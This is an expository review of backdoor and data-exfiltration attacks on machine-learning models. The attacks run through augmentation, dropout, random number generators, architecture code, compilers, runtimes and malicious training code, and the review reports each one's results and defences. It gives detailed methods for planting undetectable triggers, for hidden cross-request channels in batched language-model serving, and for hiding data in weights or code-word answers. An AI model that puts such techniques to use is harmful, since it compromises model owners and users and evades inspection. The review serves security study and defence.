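The simplest attack applies a transformation, such as a 45-degree rotation, to some of the training images and gives them the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model gave every rotated test image the attacker's label, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack. Blurring worked equally well as a trigger. These triggers may be too common for practical use, since people often take blurred or tilted photographs.

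Comparing labels before and after augmentation would expose this attack, because only the stored labels stay correct. The comparison is less informative if the owner uses CutMix, a standard method that combines parts of two images and changes the label to match.

#### Hiding the backdoor in a generator

The second attack changes no labels. It uses a generative network, which normally takes a training image and produces a new image of the same class. Rance and colleagues trained a malicious version that sometimes turns a handwritten 1 into a 0 containing the trigger. The new image keeps the label 1, so the classifier learns to read a 0 with the trigger as a 1.

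Reading the augmentation code wouldn't reveal this behaviour, because it is in the generator's weights, but looking at the generated images would. The attack also reduced accuracy too much to be stealthy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the most successful setting activated the backdoor 99.7% of the time but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 99.3% to 83.3%. The comparison model seems to have used no generated images, so some of this loss may come from the generator itself rather than the backdoor.

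#### Choosing the random settings

The third attack uses AugMix, a standard method that applies several series of simple transformations to an image and blends the results in random proportions. The malicious version chooses the proportions so that the batch's gradient resembles the gradient of a triggered batch. Unlike the order of the data, these proportions vary continuously, so the code can optimize them by gradient descent instead of trying random batches.

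After 10 normal epochs, 10 malicious batches were enough to plant the backdoor. With 128 images per batch, the backdoor worked on 95.8% of triggered images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.8% to 79.1%. Every training image had its correct label and could have come from an honest copy of AugMix, so inspecting the images probably wouldn't reveal the attack.

The code is easier to catch because it has to run a surrogate model and adjust the proportions over 200 rounds, which Rance and colleagues acknowledge takes a noticeable amount of time. They also say that careful reading of the source would reveal it. In their experiment, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's model, so an attacker who had to guess the architecture might get worse results.

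### Dropout

Dropout is a common technique to keep a network from depending too heavily on a few units (the individual values that pass between layers). At each training step, it sets a random share of the units to zero, often half, and scales up the rest. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) considers an attacker who controls only which units the dropout layer sets to zero. The layer still drops the expected share and outputs valid values, so someone checking its inputs and outputs would find nothing wrong.

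A crude attack, in which the layer always dropped the first half of each batch, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 82.8% to 79.4%. Yuan and colleagues then designed four stronger attacks. The table gives results for three of them on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Where an attack has a target class, that class is apples. Recall is the share of apple images that the model labels as apples, and precision is the share of images labelled as apples that show apples.

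| Units that the layer drops | Overall accuracy (%) | Recall for apples (%) | Precision for apples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random units (no attack) | 60.9 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| The largest values | 1.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| All units for pictures of apples | 59.7 | 0.0 | Undefined |
| A reserved group, except on a few apples | 61.2 | 98.0 | 47.1 |

Dropping the largest values stops the model from learning, probably because those values carry most of the useful information. Dropping every unit when the input is a picture of an apple keeps the model from learning that class, so it never predicts the label and precision for the class is undefined.

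The attack in the last row reserves 10% of the layer's units and trains them on only a few images of apples. Those units come to favour the label "apple" for any image. The other units learn normally and mostly outweigh this bias, but it can still determine the label in uncertain cases.

The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy because only 100 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set are apples. At the rates in the table, the normal model labels about 98 images as apples and gets 18 of them wrong, while the attacked model labels about 208 as apples and gets 110 wrong. The additional 92 wrong labels are less than 1% of the test set, and the normal model would probably have misclassified many of those images too.

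This result overstates what some attackers could achieve. Yuan and colleagues compare the best of several attacked runs with the average of five normal runs, reasoning that an attacker can train repeatedly and keep the best model. A malicious cloud provider could do that, but the author of a compromised dropout package could not.

The package author would also need the training labels, which a dropout layer doesn't normally receive. The fourth attack avoids the need for labels by grouping examples whose values look similar and treating a group as a class. The attacker can't choose which class to target, and the attack damages the model more visibly. On CIFAR-10, it reduced overall accuracy from 82.8% to between 73.4% and 81.5%, depending on when the attack took place.

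None of these attacks uses a trigger, so measuring precision and recall for every class can reveal the damage. Proving the cause is harder, because unmodified dropout could in principle have dropped the same neurons. Yuan and colleagues suggest generating the random choices in secure hardware that signs them, or with a cryptographic function whose outputs an auditor can verify later. In their experiments they replaced the dropout layer, which they acknowledge takes about as much effort as modifying the training framework. It remains untested whether an attacker could do the same by tampering only with the underlying random number generator.

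### Random number generators

Most programs get their random choices from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a seed into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. In two experiments, researchers tampered with such a generator to affect an already trained model.

#### False certificates of robustness

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing, which estimates how much an attacker would have to change an input to change the model's answer. The model's owner adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on all of them, and counts how often the most common answer appears. The noise must follow the normal distribution, or bell curve.

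If p is a cautious estimate of that answer's share and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the method certifies that no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed model's answer:

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, R is 0.32. If tampering with the noise makes the model appear to give the same answer 99% of the time, R rises to 0.58, which makes the certificate 1.8 times as large even though the model is no more robust.

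Dahiya and colleagues modified PCG64, the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. NumPy uses each 64-bit number from the generator to produce one value of noise, and one bit of that number sets the value's sign. One attack changed that bit in some of the numbers so that positive noise became more common. Another changed the bits that determine a region of the bell curve, which moved the noise closer to zero.

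The experiment used 500 images from CIFAR-10. At the strongest setting, where all the noise was positive, one image received a certificate 81 times too large. About 28% of the images that kept the same predicted class had certificates at least 1.5 times too large. In the two settings that were hardest to detect, the worst certificates were about 18 and 6 times too large.

The paper says that the attack passes NIST's randomness tests, but in its own results, three of those tests caught every version of the attack on streams of a million bits. Only about 30% of the streams from the two subtlest versions passed the test that counts ones and zeros, while NIST expects at least 98% to pass. Those two versions escaped detection only on shorter streams, although NIST permits streams as short as 100 bits for these tests.

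A million bits is a small sample, equal to fewer than 16,000 of the generator's numbers. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 2,000 times as many. But the full set of tests takes hours, so Dahiya and colleagues consider it impractical to run continuously. They also recommend testing the finished noise, because numbers that look uniform can still produce a distorted bell curve. The most common test of this kind caught all but the subtlest of the tampered versions they tried it on.

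#### Control over generated images

You, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionHijack*, attacked diffusion models, which create an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. In the simplest setting, the starting noise z and the user's prompt c completely determine the image:

$$\text{image} = f_\theta(z, c)$$

The attack replaces the function that supplies the noise z. One version always returns noise the attacker chose in advance, while another fixes the random number generator's seed so that any later random steps also repeat. The model's weights don't change, so comparing them with the official release doesn't detect the attack.

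You et al. tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two images are identical. When the attacker knew the prompt, the model's image matched the attacker's with a score of 1.00 in every trial. This is expected when both the noise and the prompt are fixed, but an attacker could exploit it by searching in advance for noise that produces a harmful image from a common prompt.

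The paper's evidence that the attack works regardless of the prompt is weak. When the attacker didn't know the prompt, similarity was only 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was random. Two ordinary images made from the same prompt score about 0.18. The paper also reports that harmful images evaded a safety filter in 98% to 100% of trials, citing "cosine distances" of 2.2 to 2.6. A cosine distance can't exceed 2, so those figures can't be correct as described.

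An owner could detect the attack by running the same prompt with several seeds, because the images should differ. More directly, the owner could compare the starting noise with a trusted generator's output for the same seed.

#### Whether the defence needs quantum hardware

You et al. propose a hardware device that generates random numbers from quantum measurements. When they used it, similarity between images returned to normal levels. Their test doesn't show that quantum randomness caused this, because they also bypassed the compromised function by passing the new noise directly to the model. They did not test noise from a trusted conventional generator supplied in the same way.

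A conventional generator should be enough, because the attacker needs to know or choose the noise, and a sound cryptographic generator with a secret, unpredictable seed prevents both. The paper concedes that random numbers from the operating system or the processor would resist both versions of the attack. It argues that quantum devices offer a stronger guarantee because their output is unpredictable even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, but this attack overwrites the noise rather than predicting it.

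Quantum hardware can't prevent overwriting either. Malicious code between the device and the model could discard the quantum numbers and supply its own. In the experiments, the device generated the numbers in advance and the computer loaded them from storage, so an attacker with enough access could have replaced the stored file. The priority is to protect the whole path from the generator to the model. A conventional generator is also easier to audit, since the owner can record the seed and repeat the calculation on a trusted machine.

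### Provably undetectable backdoors

A determined owner has some way to detect each of the attacks above. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* examines whether an attacker could make a backdoor that no practical examination of the model would find. It describes two types of construction and proves a different guarantee for each.

In the paper's definition, a malicious training procedure produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the classifier's yes-or-no answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner who receives a classifier can do noticeably better than guessing whether the honest or the malicious procedure produced it. "Efficient" means that the examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so an examiner with unlimited time might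 still succeed.

The guarantee also depends on what the examiner can see. Black-box undetectability holds against an examiner who can only send inputs to the classifier and read its answers, while white-box undetectability holds even if the examiner also has the architecture, the weights and the training data. "Black-box" and "white-box" usually describe an attacker's knowledge, but here they describe the examiner's.

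#### Adding a signature check

One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier without tampering with the randomness of training. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. In outline, the altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. In a loan application, the signature could be spread over digits too small to affect an unaltered model's decision.

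The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. Under that assumption, an examiner who only queries the model and lacks the secret key can't find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree. Someone who has seen several working triggers still can't make a new one. The paper also shows how to make this backdoor survive further training by gradient descent.

The guarantee covers only black-box examination. The signature check is part of the model, so someone who studies the weights might find it.

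#### Changing only the random draws

The other construction works for far fewer models, but its backdoor is white-box undetectable. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data and changes only the algorithm's random draws. The paper proves this for two types of model:

- Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen cosine waves and then learns how to combine the results.
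- Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

Cosine waves give a simple picture of how such a backdoor can work. Shifting a cosine by half a cycle reverses its sign:

$$\cos(t + \pi) = -\cos(t)$$

Suppose the attacker draws the waves so that one secret change to the input shifts almost all of them by about half a cycle. If the classifier bases its answer on the sign of a weighted sum of the waves, that change reverses the answer, whatever weights training produces.

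The draws must look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret, and proving that they do requires cryptographic assumptions. For Random Fourier Features, the proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. Roughly, this means that nobody can efficiently distinguish certain data with a hidden wave-like pattern from truly random data. That assumption follows from the difficulty of problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids of points), which cryptographers already use to design encryption.

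The proof for the ReLU networks assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. This is the problem of finding a direction that involves only a few variables and along which the data vary unusually. Its difficulty rests on the difficulty of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, so the theorems are conditional on them.

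If the assumptions hold, the backdoor stays undetectable even when the attacker hands over the random draws along with the model. Dahiya and colleagues' altered generator does not meet this standard, because simple statistical tests can distinguish its outputs from those of an unaltered generator.

#### Limits of the theorems

The white-box proofs don't cover commonly used deep networks, in which training adjusts every layer and not just how the final features combine. The paper leaves open whether attackers could plant similar backdoors through other popular training algorithms, and whether the backdoors made from random draws can survive further training.

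The proofs concern an examiner who receives the finished model, so an auditor who can also control where the random draws come from is in a stronger position. The paper suggests that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could produce them jointly, provided at least one is honest. Either measure would block the backdoor made from random draws, because the attacker has no other way to plant it, but neither would block the backdoor that uses a signature check.

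Another suggestion is to add random noise to each input when the model is in use, which may disrupt a trigger without anyone having to find it. This works only if the owner knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, since an attacker who expects the noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change. The noise would also have to come from a generator that the attacker doesn't control.

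## Trojans in model architecture, compiler and runtime code

An owner who suspects a backdoor in a model's weights can discard them and retrain from random values, using trusted data and a trusted training script. Retraining doesn't remove the backdoor if the malicious logic is in the code that defines the network's architecture, the compiler that translates the network for a processor, or the runtime that executes it.

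### A fixed path through the network

A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the connections between them. Many of these operations, such as averaging neighbouring pixels, have no weights, so training does not change them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a backdoor entirely from such operations.

The attack adds a connection that carries the original image past the early layers of the network to a later one. On this connection, a few fixed operations turn the image into numbers that are small for most images but very large if the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard. The later layer adds these numbers to its own values. Most images therefore get their usual label, but when an image contains the checkerboard, the large numbers outweigh the information that the earlier layers extracted.

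The connection has to begin at the original image because the attacker can't predict the weights, and so can't tell what a checkerboard would look like after several layers.

The detector starts from a function of each pixel's brightness p, which runs from −1 for black to 1 for white:

$$w(p) = \left(e^{\beta p} - \delta\right)^{\alpha}$$

The attacker chooses the constants α, β and δ. For each 3-by-3 patch of the image, the detector then computes

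$$A = \text{average of } w(p) \; \times \; \text{average of } w(-p)$$

The average of w(p) is large only if the patch contains white pixels, and the average of w(−p) is large only if it contains black ones. With β = δ = 1 and α = 10, w is about 224 for a white pixel and 0.01 for a black one. An all-white patch gives A ≈ 2.3, while a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels gives A ≈ 12,400.

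An average doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so by this formula any patch with the same mix of pure black and pure white pixels scores equally high. Printed text in an image might therefore trigger the backdoor by accident.

### Retraining from scratch

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared this backdoor with two that are in the weights. One was a BadNets backdoor, which comes from poisoned training data, and the other was made by editing a trained model's weights by hand.

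If the victim uses the attacker's model as it is, the architectural backdoor has no advantage over BadNets. On CIFAR-10, the checkerboard trigger reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, which is no better than random guessing among 10 classes. The BadNets trigger reduced it from 81.2% to 10.1%.

The results diverged once the victim did some training. In one test, the attacker supplied a model for German traffic signs and the victim fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one epoch and the BadNets backdoor gradually faded, but the architectural one remained.

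In the most demanding test, the victim kept the architecture but reset all the weights to random values, then trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The experimenters repeated this training 50 times for each kind of backdoor. Both weight-based backdoors disappeared. The architectural backdoor still cut accuracy about eightfold, to chance, whenever the checkerboard was present (one passage in the paper says tenfold). It also caused what the paper calls a modest loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, which an owner could notice by comparing the model with one built from a trusted definition of the same architecture.

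This design can make the model answer wrongly, but the attacker can't choose which wrong answer it gives, because the design disturbs all the possible answers in the same way. In one example, the retrained model labelled every triggered photograph as Will Smith, a label the attacker hadn't chosen. The attack can also fail if the detector responds too often during training, since the weights may then learn to cancel its effect.

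### Arbitrary triggers and chosen answers

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed most of these limits by building logic gates from operations without weights. The basic component is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. An attacker can build any yes-or-no rule from NAND gates, and so can use any trigger that such a rule can describe. Further fixed operations can raise the score of whichever class the attacker wants.

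Their proof that a backdoor can survive any amount of training is short. Let f(x) be the network's output, and let d(x) be a detector that equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The altered network computes

$$f^*(x) = f(x)\,\bigl(1 - d(x)\bigr)$$

This equals f(x) when the trigger is absent and zero when it is present, whatever the weights in f are. Training on triggered examples can't correct the fault, because multiplying the output by zero also makes the gradient zero.

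The guarantee applies only if the victim uses the network exactly as the attacker wrote it. Langford and colleagues found that adding trainable layers before and after the network can disrupt the backdoor, because the new layers may distort the trigger before it reaches the detector.

They classified architectural backdoors into 12 types, according to how the network detects the trigger, how the signal travels, and whether the attacker chooses the resulting answer. In tests on CIFAR-10, all 12 worked on every triggered image without reducing accuracy on ordinary images, which is expected of fixed logic. More surprisingly, a backdoored network and a clean one trained from the same random seed ended up with bit-for-bit identical weights, so comparing weights would not reveal the backdoor.

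The backdoors leave other evidence that is easier to find. The median backdoor added nine lines to the network's definition and made the model 5.4% slower, although one type made it more than 100 times slower. The additions also appear in the computational graph, often as an unusual path from the input to a late layer.

These backdoors may still be difficult to find by eye. Langford and colleagues gave 11 people, most of them students, two minutes to look for backdoors in each of several network definitions. In 30 viewings of backdoored networks, the participants identified the backdoor 37% of the time. Langford and colleagues treat this result as anecdotal. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes the participants as professional reviewers, which overstates their experience.

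#### Evidence from public models

Childress and colleagues also discuss a scanner from the security company Protect AI. The scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings across 51,700 models. The warnings seem to cover many kinds of problem, but some concerned structures that resemble architectural backdoors, including one in SoccerTwos, a publicly available model file. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can activate any of these structures, so they may be harmless.

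Unusual structures are especially hard to judge in networks designed by software. These networks often contain connections that no human would have chosen, so a malicious one can look like the rest.

#### Reaching other users' requests

Most architectural backdoors affect only the input that contains the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes one that affects other users' inputs, including inputs to language models. Servers often group requests from several users into one batch because this is faster, and the model should process each request independently. The backdoor adds a hidden connection between the requests. The paper reports that an attacker whose request is in the batch can then read, replace or subtly bias another user's output.

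Testing the model on one request at a time wouldn't reveal this. An owner would need to check the graph for any operation that carries values from one request to another.

### A malicious compiler

A compiler can add similar logic after the owner has checked the architecture and trained the model. This resembles Thompson's attack, except that the compiler targets a neural network instead of a login program. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the approach by modifying TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, to insert a trigger detector during compilation. If the detector finds the trigger, the compiled model returns the attacker's output instead of its own.

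The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between successive uses of the word "and". The example in the paper uses seven spacings of up to nine tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), so the number of possible patterns is

$$9^7 = 4{,}782{,}969 \approx 2^{22}$$

Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match. For images, the trigger changes some of the colour values in a 10-by-10-pixel patch by the smallest possible step. Each of the patch's 300 colour values, three per pixel, either changes or doesn't, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

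Clifford and colleagues claim that nobody can find the backdoor just by querying the model. This is convincing for images, because no computer could try 2³⁰⁰ patterns. It is less convincing for text, because a tester who knew the general scheme could try 4.8 million patterns on a small model. They claim only that this number would deter a casual defender.

The backdoor worked on all triggered images and texts and didn't change accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a compiled BERT model, examined with Ghidra, which turns compiled programs into something closer to readable code, the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines. Three of the functions it called had revealing names, one of which mentioned a "sliding window", but an attacker who distributes an already compiled model can remove such names. Comparing the compiled model with one produced from the same source by a clean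 copy of the same compiler, using the same settings, should make the additional code much easier to spot.

An attacker could get this logic to victims in several ways:

- Submit new code to the compiler's maintainers, for instance to support a new kind of processor.
- Distribute a tampered compiler that users install without building it from source.
- Distribute a model that has already been through the malicious compiler.

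The Trojan has to appear in the compiler's public source only if the attacker submits it to the maintainers as new code. Careful line-by-line reading could find it there, but Clifford and colleagues warn that automated bug-finding tools would probably miss it because it contains no ordinary programming error.

### An honest compiler and a crafted model

An unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the attack in the weights of a model that the victim downloads. This is weight poisoning rather than a trojan in the compiler, so auditing the compiler's source would find nothing malicious.

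The attack exploits rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers introduce similar tiny differences when they rearrange and merge calculations to make models faster. When Chen and colleagues compared ordinary models before and after compilation on 100 inputs each, the outputs differed by less than one millionth and the predicted labels never changed.

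Their attack exploits such a difference by placing a threshold inside the network. Suppose that, for a triggered image, one internal value is 0.9999999 before compilation and 1.0000001 afterwards. If the next operation outputs zero for anything below 1, it outputs zero in the original model but a small nonzero value in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to turn that small value into the chosen label, and selects the trigger and the threshold together so that ordinary images stay below the threshold in both versions.

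Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on CPUs and GPUs. The table shows how often the classifiers gave triggered images the attacker's label.

| Number of classes | Before compilation (%) | After compilation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7–10.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.0–1.5 | 99.9–100 |
| 200 | 0.6–1.9 | 96.6–100 |

The figures before compilation are close to chance. On ordinary images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time. The crafted models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but someone who downloads a model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

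Four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious in the model before compilation. Scanning the compiled version would be more relevant, but compiled models often lack the code for computing gradients, which some detectors need. An owner could instead search for inputs on which the two versions give very different outputs. Such a difference would be suspicious, although finding one without knowing the trigger could take a long search.

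Moving the model to other hardware is an unreliable defence. The researchers prepared one model for a single compiler on a CPU, and its trojan worked at full strength in every setting they tried. In another model, the trojan worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. It did no better than chance with the same compiler on a CPU, or with the other two compilers on either processor, so tests in those settings would miss it.

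#### Naturally occurring triggers

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and reported "natural triggers" in 31. They searched for inputs that left a model almost undecided between two answers, so that rounding differences from compilation were enough to change the result. They then removed unimportant parts of those inputs and treated the rest as the trigger.

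This finding shows only that compilation can change a popular model's answer when two answers are nearly tied, whereas a planted backdoor can override an answer that the model would otherwise give with confidence. There is no suggestion that anyone planted triggers in these 31 models.

### Malicious runtime extensions

The extension that Rahaman and colleagues built for ONNX Runtime acts while a model is training. Its main purpose is to strengthen a data-poisoning attack that would otherwise be too small to work. The attacker's partner adds an ordinary visual trigger to an image, then adds a faint pattern c that looks like random noise. The extension has a copy of the same pattern and computes a score for every training image x:

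$$\rho(x) = \frac{x \cdot c}{c \cdot c}$$

The dot means to multiply the corresponding values of the two images and add up the results. For an ordinary image, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the score is close to zero. For a marked image, the score is close to the strength at which the partner added the pattern. Because the pattern covers the whole image, cropping or recolouring part of it doesn't hide the mark.

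When the extension finds a marked image, it removes the noise pattern so that the model learns the visual trigger instead. It then inserts the image into the next 200 batches and multiplies the resulting gradient by five, which makes one image count about 1,000 times as much. Rahaman and colleagues say this raises the effective share of poisoned data from 0.02% to 20%. The 20% seems to refer to a single CIFAR-10 class, because one image is 0.02% of a class but only 0.002% of the full training set.

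#### How well the amplification works

With a single poisoned image, the backdoor worked more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Without the extension, poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10 gave success rates of only 0.9% for a visible white square and 10.1% for a subtle warping of the image.

The unaided attacks seem unusually weak, though. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the white square worked only 68.7% of the time. Clifford and colleagues list success rates of 90% to 94% for the original BadNets experiments, which used different data. The extension may therefore improve less on a well-executed poisoning attack than these results suggest, unless the attacker can supply only a few images.

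Five malware scanners found nothing wrong with the extension. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to the scanners' lack of rules for trojans in machine-learning runtimes, so the result reflects the scanners' limits more than how well the extension hides. An owner could train the model twice, with and without the extension, using the same starting weights and data order, and compare the results. The comparison should continue into the second epoch, because the extension uses the first to count marked images and decide how often to repeat them.

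#### Leaking the training settings

The extension can also reveal the hyperparameters that a company used to train a language model. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that finding these by trial and error could take up to 20 days of GPU time for a model with 7 billion weights. The extension needs to send only a position in a list of likely values, which the partner must have in advance. Identifying one of 16 possible learning rates, for example, takes four bits.

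If the company publishes the weights, the extension hides each bit by slightly adjusting a group of 1,024 large weights at the end of training. Fine-tuning changes individual weights, but the changes mostly cancel across the group. If the public can only query the model, the extension instead trains it to answer particular questions with code words. In one example, a question about a notebook entry produces the word "willow", which stands for a certain learning rate.

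Both methods recovered the settings without error in 19 combinations of models and datasets. A tester could expose the altered groups by comparing the published weights with those from a run without the extension. The code words are harder to find because the tester would have to guess the questions.

### Changing weights in memory

An attacker who can run code beside a deployed model can change its weights in memory without interfering with its training or compilation, as in the 2020 attack by Costales and colleagues. Clifford and colleagues cite a later attack by Qi and colleagues that also changes the weights of a running model and assumes some control over the operating system. They report that this backdoor worked about 96% of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.3%.

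This live patching requires write access to the running model's memory. That is a demanding assumption, and an attacker with such access could probably do other damage too. The attack leaves the stored weights unchanged, so checking the stored file would miss it. Comparing the weights in memory with that file would reveal the attack, provided the attacker can't tamper with the comparison.

### What removes each kind of backdoor

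The entry for retraining an architectural backdoor comes from direct experiments. Most other entries follow from where the malicious logic or altered weights are located. "Replacing the weights" means loading clean weights while keeping the rest of the software.

| Attack | Retraining from scratch | Replacing the weights | Moving to another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural backdoor | Remains | Remains | Remains if the owner copies the network definition |
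| Malicious compiler | Returns if the owner uses the same compiler | Returns if the owner uses the same compiler | Remains in the compiled model, but recompiling with a clean compiler removes it |
| Crafted model and honest compiler | Disappears | Disappears | Depends on the compiler and processor |
| Runtime extension that strengthens a backdoor during training | Returns if the extension and the marked images are still present | Disappears until the next training run | Remains in the weights |
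| Runtime extension that changes outputs during use | Remains | Remains | Disappears unless the new machine has the extension |
| Live patching | Disappears until the attacker patches the new model | Disappears until the attacker patches the new weights | Disappears if the owner copies the stored file and the attacker has no access to the new machine |

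## Training code that leaks the training data

Rahaman and colleagues' runtime extension hides a few training settings in a model's weights. Malicious training code can use the weights to leak the training data itself, such as photographs or private documents, while the model still does its normal task.

In the threat model of Song and colleagues, the client runs the attacker's code in a sealed environment, so the data can leave only inside the trained model. The client runs the usual accuracy tests, accepts or rejects the model, and then wipes the environment. If the model passes, the client either publishes its weights or lets outsiders query it. The malicious code therefore has to store the data in the model without lowering its accuracy so much that the client rejects it.

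### Spare bits in the weights

The simplest method starts after training has finished. Song and colleagues' models stored each weight as a 32-bit number, which is more precise than a classifier needs, so the code can overwrite the lowest bits with data. Changing the lowest 16 bits alters a weight by less than 1%. A model with a million weights could then carry

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 16 \text{ bits} = 16{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits} = 2 \text{ MB}$$

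An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes, so 2 MB holds about 650 such images.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, a network with 460,000 weights stored 18 hidden bits in each weight, about 1 MB in total, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.89% to 92.75%. A simpler model with 2.6 million weights, which sorted newsgroup posts by topic, stored 70% of its training documents in compressed form, and its accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of normal. The attacker recovers the data perfectly because the weights contain an exact copy of the bits.

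An owner can destroy any hidden data, without knowing whether it exists, by replacing the low bits with random ones. Like the attack itself, this barely reduces accuracy, because the low bits have little effect on the model's output. Converting the model to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, also discards the lowest 16 bits of every weight and would erase all 650 images in the example above.

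### Shaping the weights during training

Malicious code can also store data gradually by adding a term to the loss. In one version, the code makes a list s of secret values, one per weight, such as the brightness of each pixel in a set of training images. It then adds

$$C = -\lambda \,\bigl|\operatorname{corr}(\theta, s)\bigr|$$

The correlation, corr, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the weights θ rise and fall with the secret values. Training reduces the total loss, which pushes the weights to follow the pixels, and the constant λ sets the strength of this push. To recover the images, the attacker maps the smallest weight to black and the largest to white, and scales the rest in between. If the correlation is negative, light and dark are reversed in the recovered images.

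A more accurate version stores one bit in the sign of each weight. If sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the secret bit, and N is the number of weights, the added term is

$$P = \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\, -\theta_i s_i)$$

A weight of 0.3 adds nothing to the sum if its secret value is +1 and adds 0.3 if it is −1, so training pushes each weight toward the sign of its secret value. Each greyscale pixel takes eight weights instead of one, so the model can store only an eighth as many images.

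Song and colleagues warn that a reviewer may mistake either term for an ordinary regularizer. The reviewer can check what the term depends on, since a standard regularizer depends only on the weights, while these terms also depend on the training data. The finished weights may also look unusual, because the correlation method noticeably changes their distribution and the sign method crowds them closer to zero. To notice this, the owner has to know what a normal distribution looks like for that network.

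### GradLock

Owners often compress or fine-tune a model before releasing it, which can destroy data stored in the low bits of its weights. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes an attack called GradLock that stores data in whole weights instead. Before training starts, the code copies images into some of the weights in the classifier, the last few layers of the network. It then blocks the gradients for those weights so that the optimizer doesn't change them, and training adjusts the other weights to compensate.

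With each colour value x scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the stored weight is

$$w = \alpha x$$

and the attacker recovers x by dividing by α. The experiments used α = 0.01, so a value of 0.8 becomes a weight of 0.008. This takes up far more of the model than the low-bit method. Even if the images filled all of a million weights, they would number only about 325 at 32 by 32 pixels, and the model would have no weights left for its real task.

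Kim and colleagues tested GradLock on images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and celebrity faces, using three convolutional networks and two transformers. They stored 100 images, each 64 by 64 pixels, in each model. An attacker with the released weights could recover almost exact copies, with a similarity score of 1.000, in under a second. Accuracy fell by less than 1% even when the code locked 82.5% of the weights in the layer, but some classifiers with narrow layers lost more than 7%.

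The faces stored with GradLock remained recognisable after the researchers rounded the weights to 8 bits, or removed 30% of them and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs. The low-bit method failed completely in these tests. However, the evidence that GradLock's faces survive is mainly a set of example images, and the fine-tuning used a very small step size.

The attack also needs a large classifier. A 64-by-64 colour image takes up 12,288 weights, but the final layer of a standard ResNet-18 with 10 classes has only 5,120. The classifiers in these experiments had layers 1,024 units wide, so an owner who compared the network with its standard definition could notice the extra layers. Comparing the weights before and after training should also expose the attack, because ordinary training changes nearly all of them. As a defence, Kim and colleagues suggest reordering the units in a layer together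 with their connections. The model then gives the same answers, but the attacker no longer knows where the images are.

The researchers gave the malicious code to 30 final-year software students to see whether they would notice it. They report that 16.7% tried to inspect the code and 93.3% ran it without examining it, but these figures can't both be right. The study suggests that few inexperienced users inspect the code, but it doesn't give a reliable rate.

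### Labels that carry data

All of these methods require access to the model's weights. If the attacker can only query the model, the code can instead hide data in the labels of extra training examples. Song and colleagues do this with malicious augmentation code, which generates meaningless images by a fixed procedure and gives them labels that encode the secret data. The model memorises these labels during normal training. The attacker later generates the same images, sends them to the model and decodes the data from the labels it predicts.

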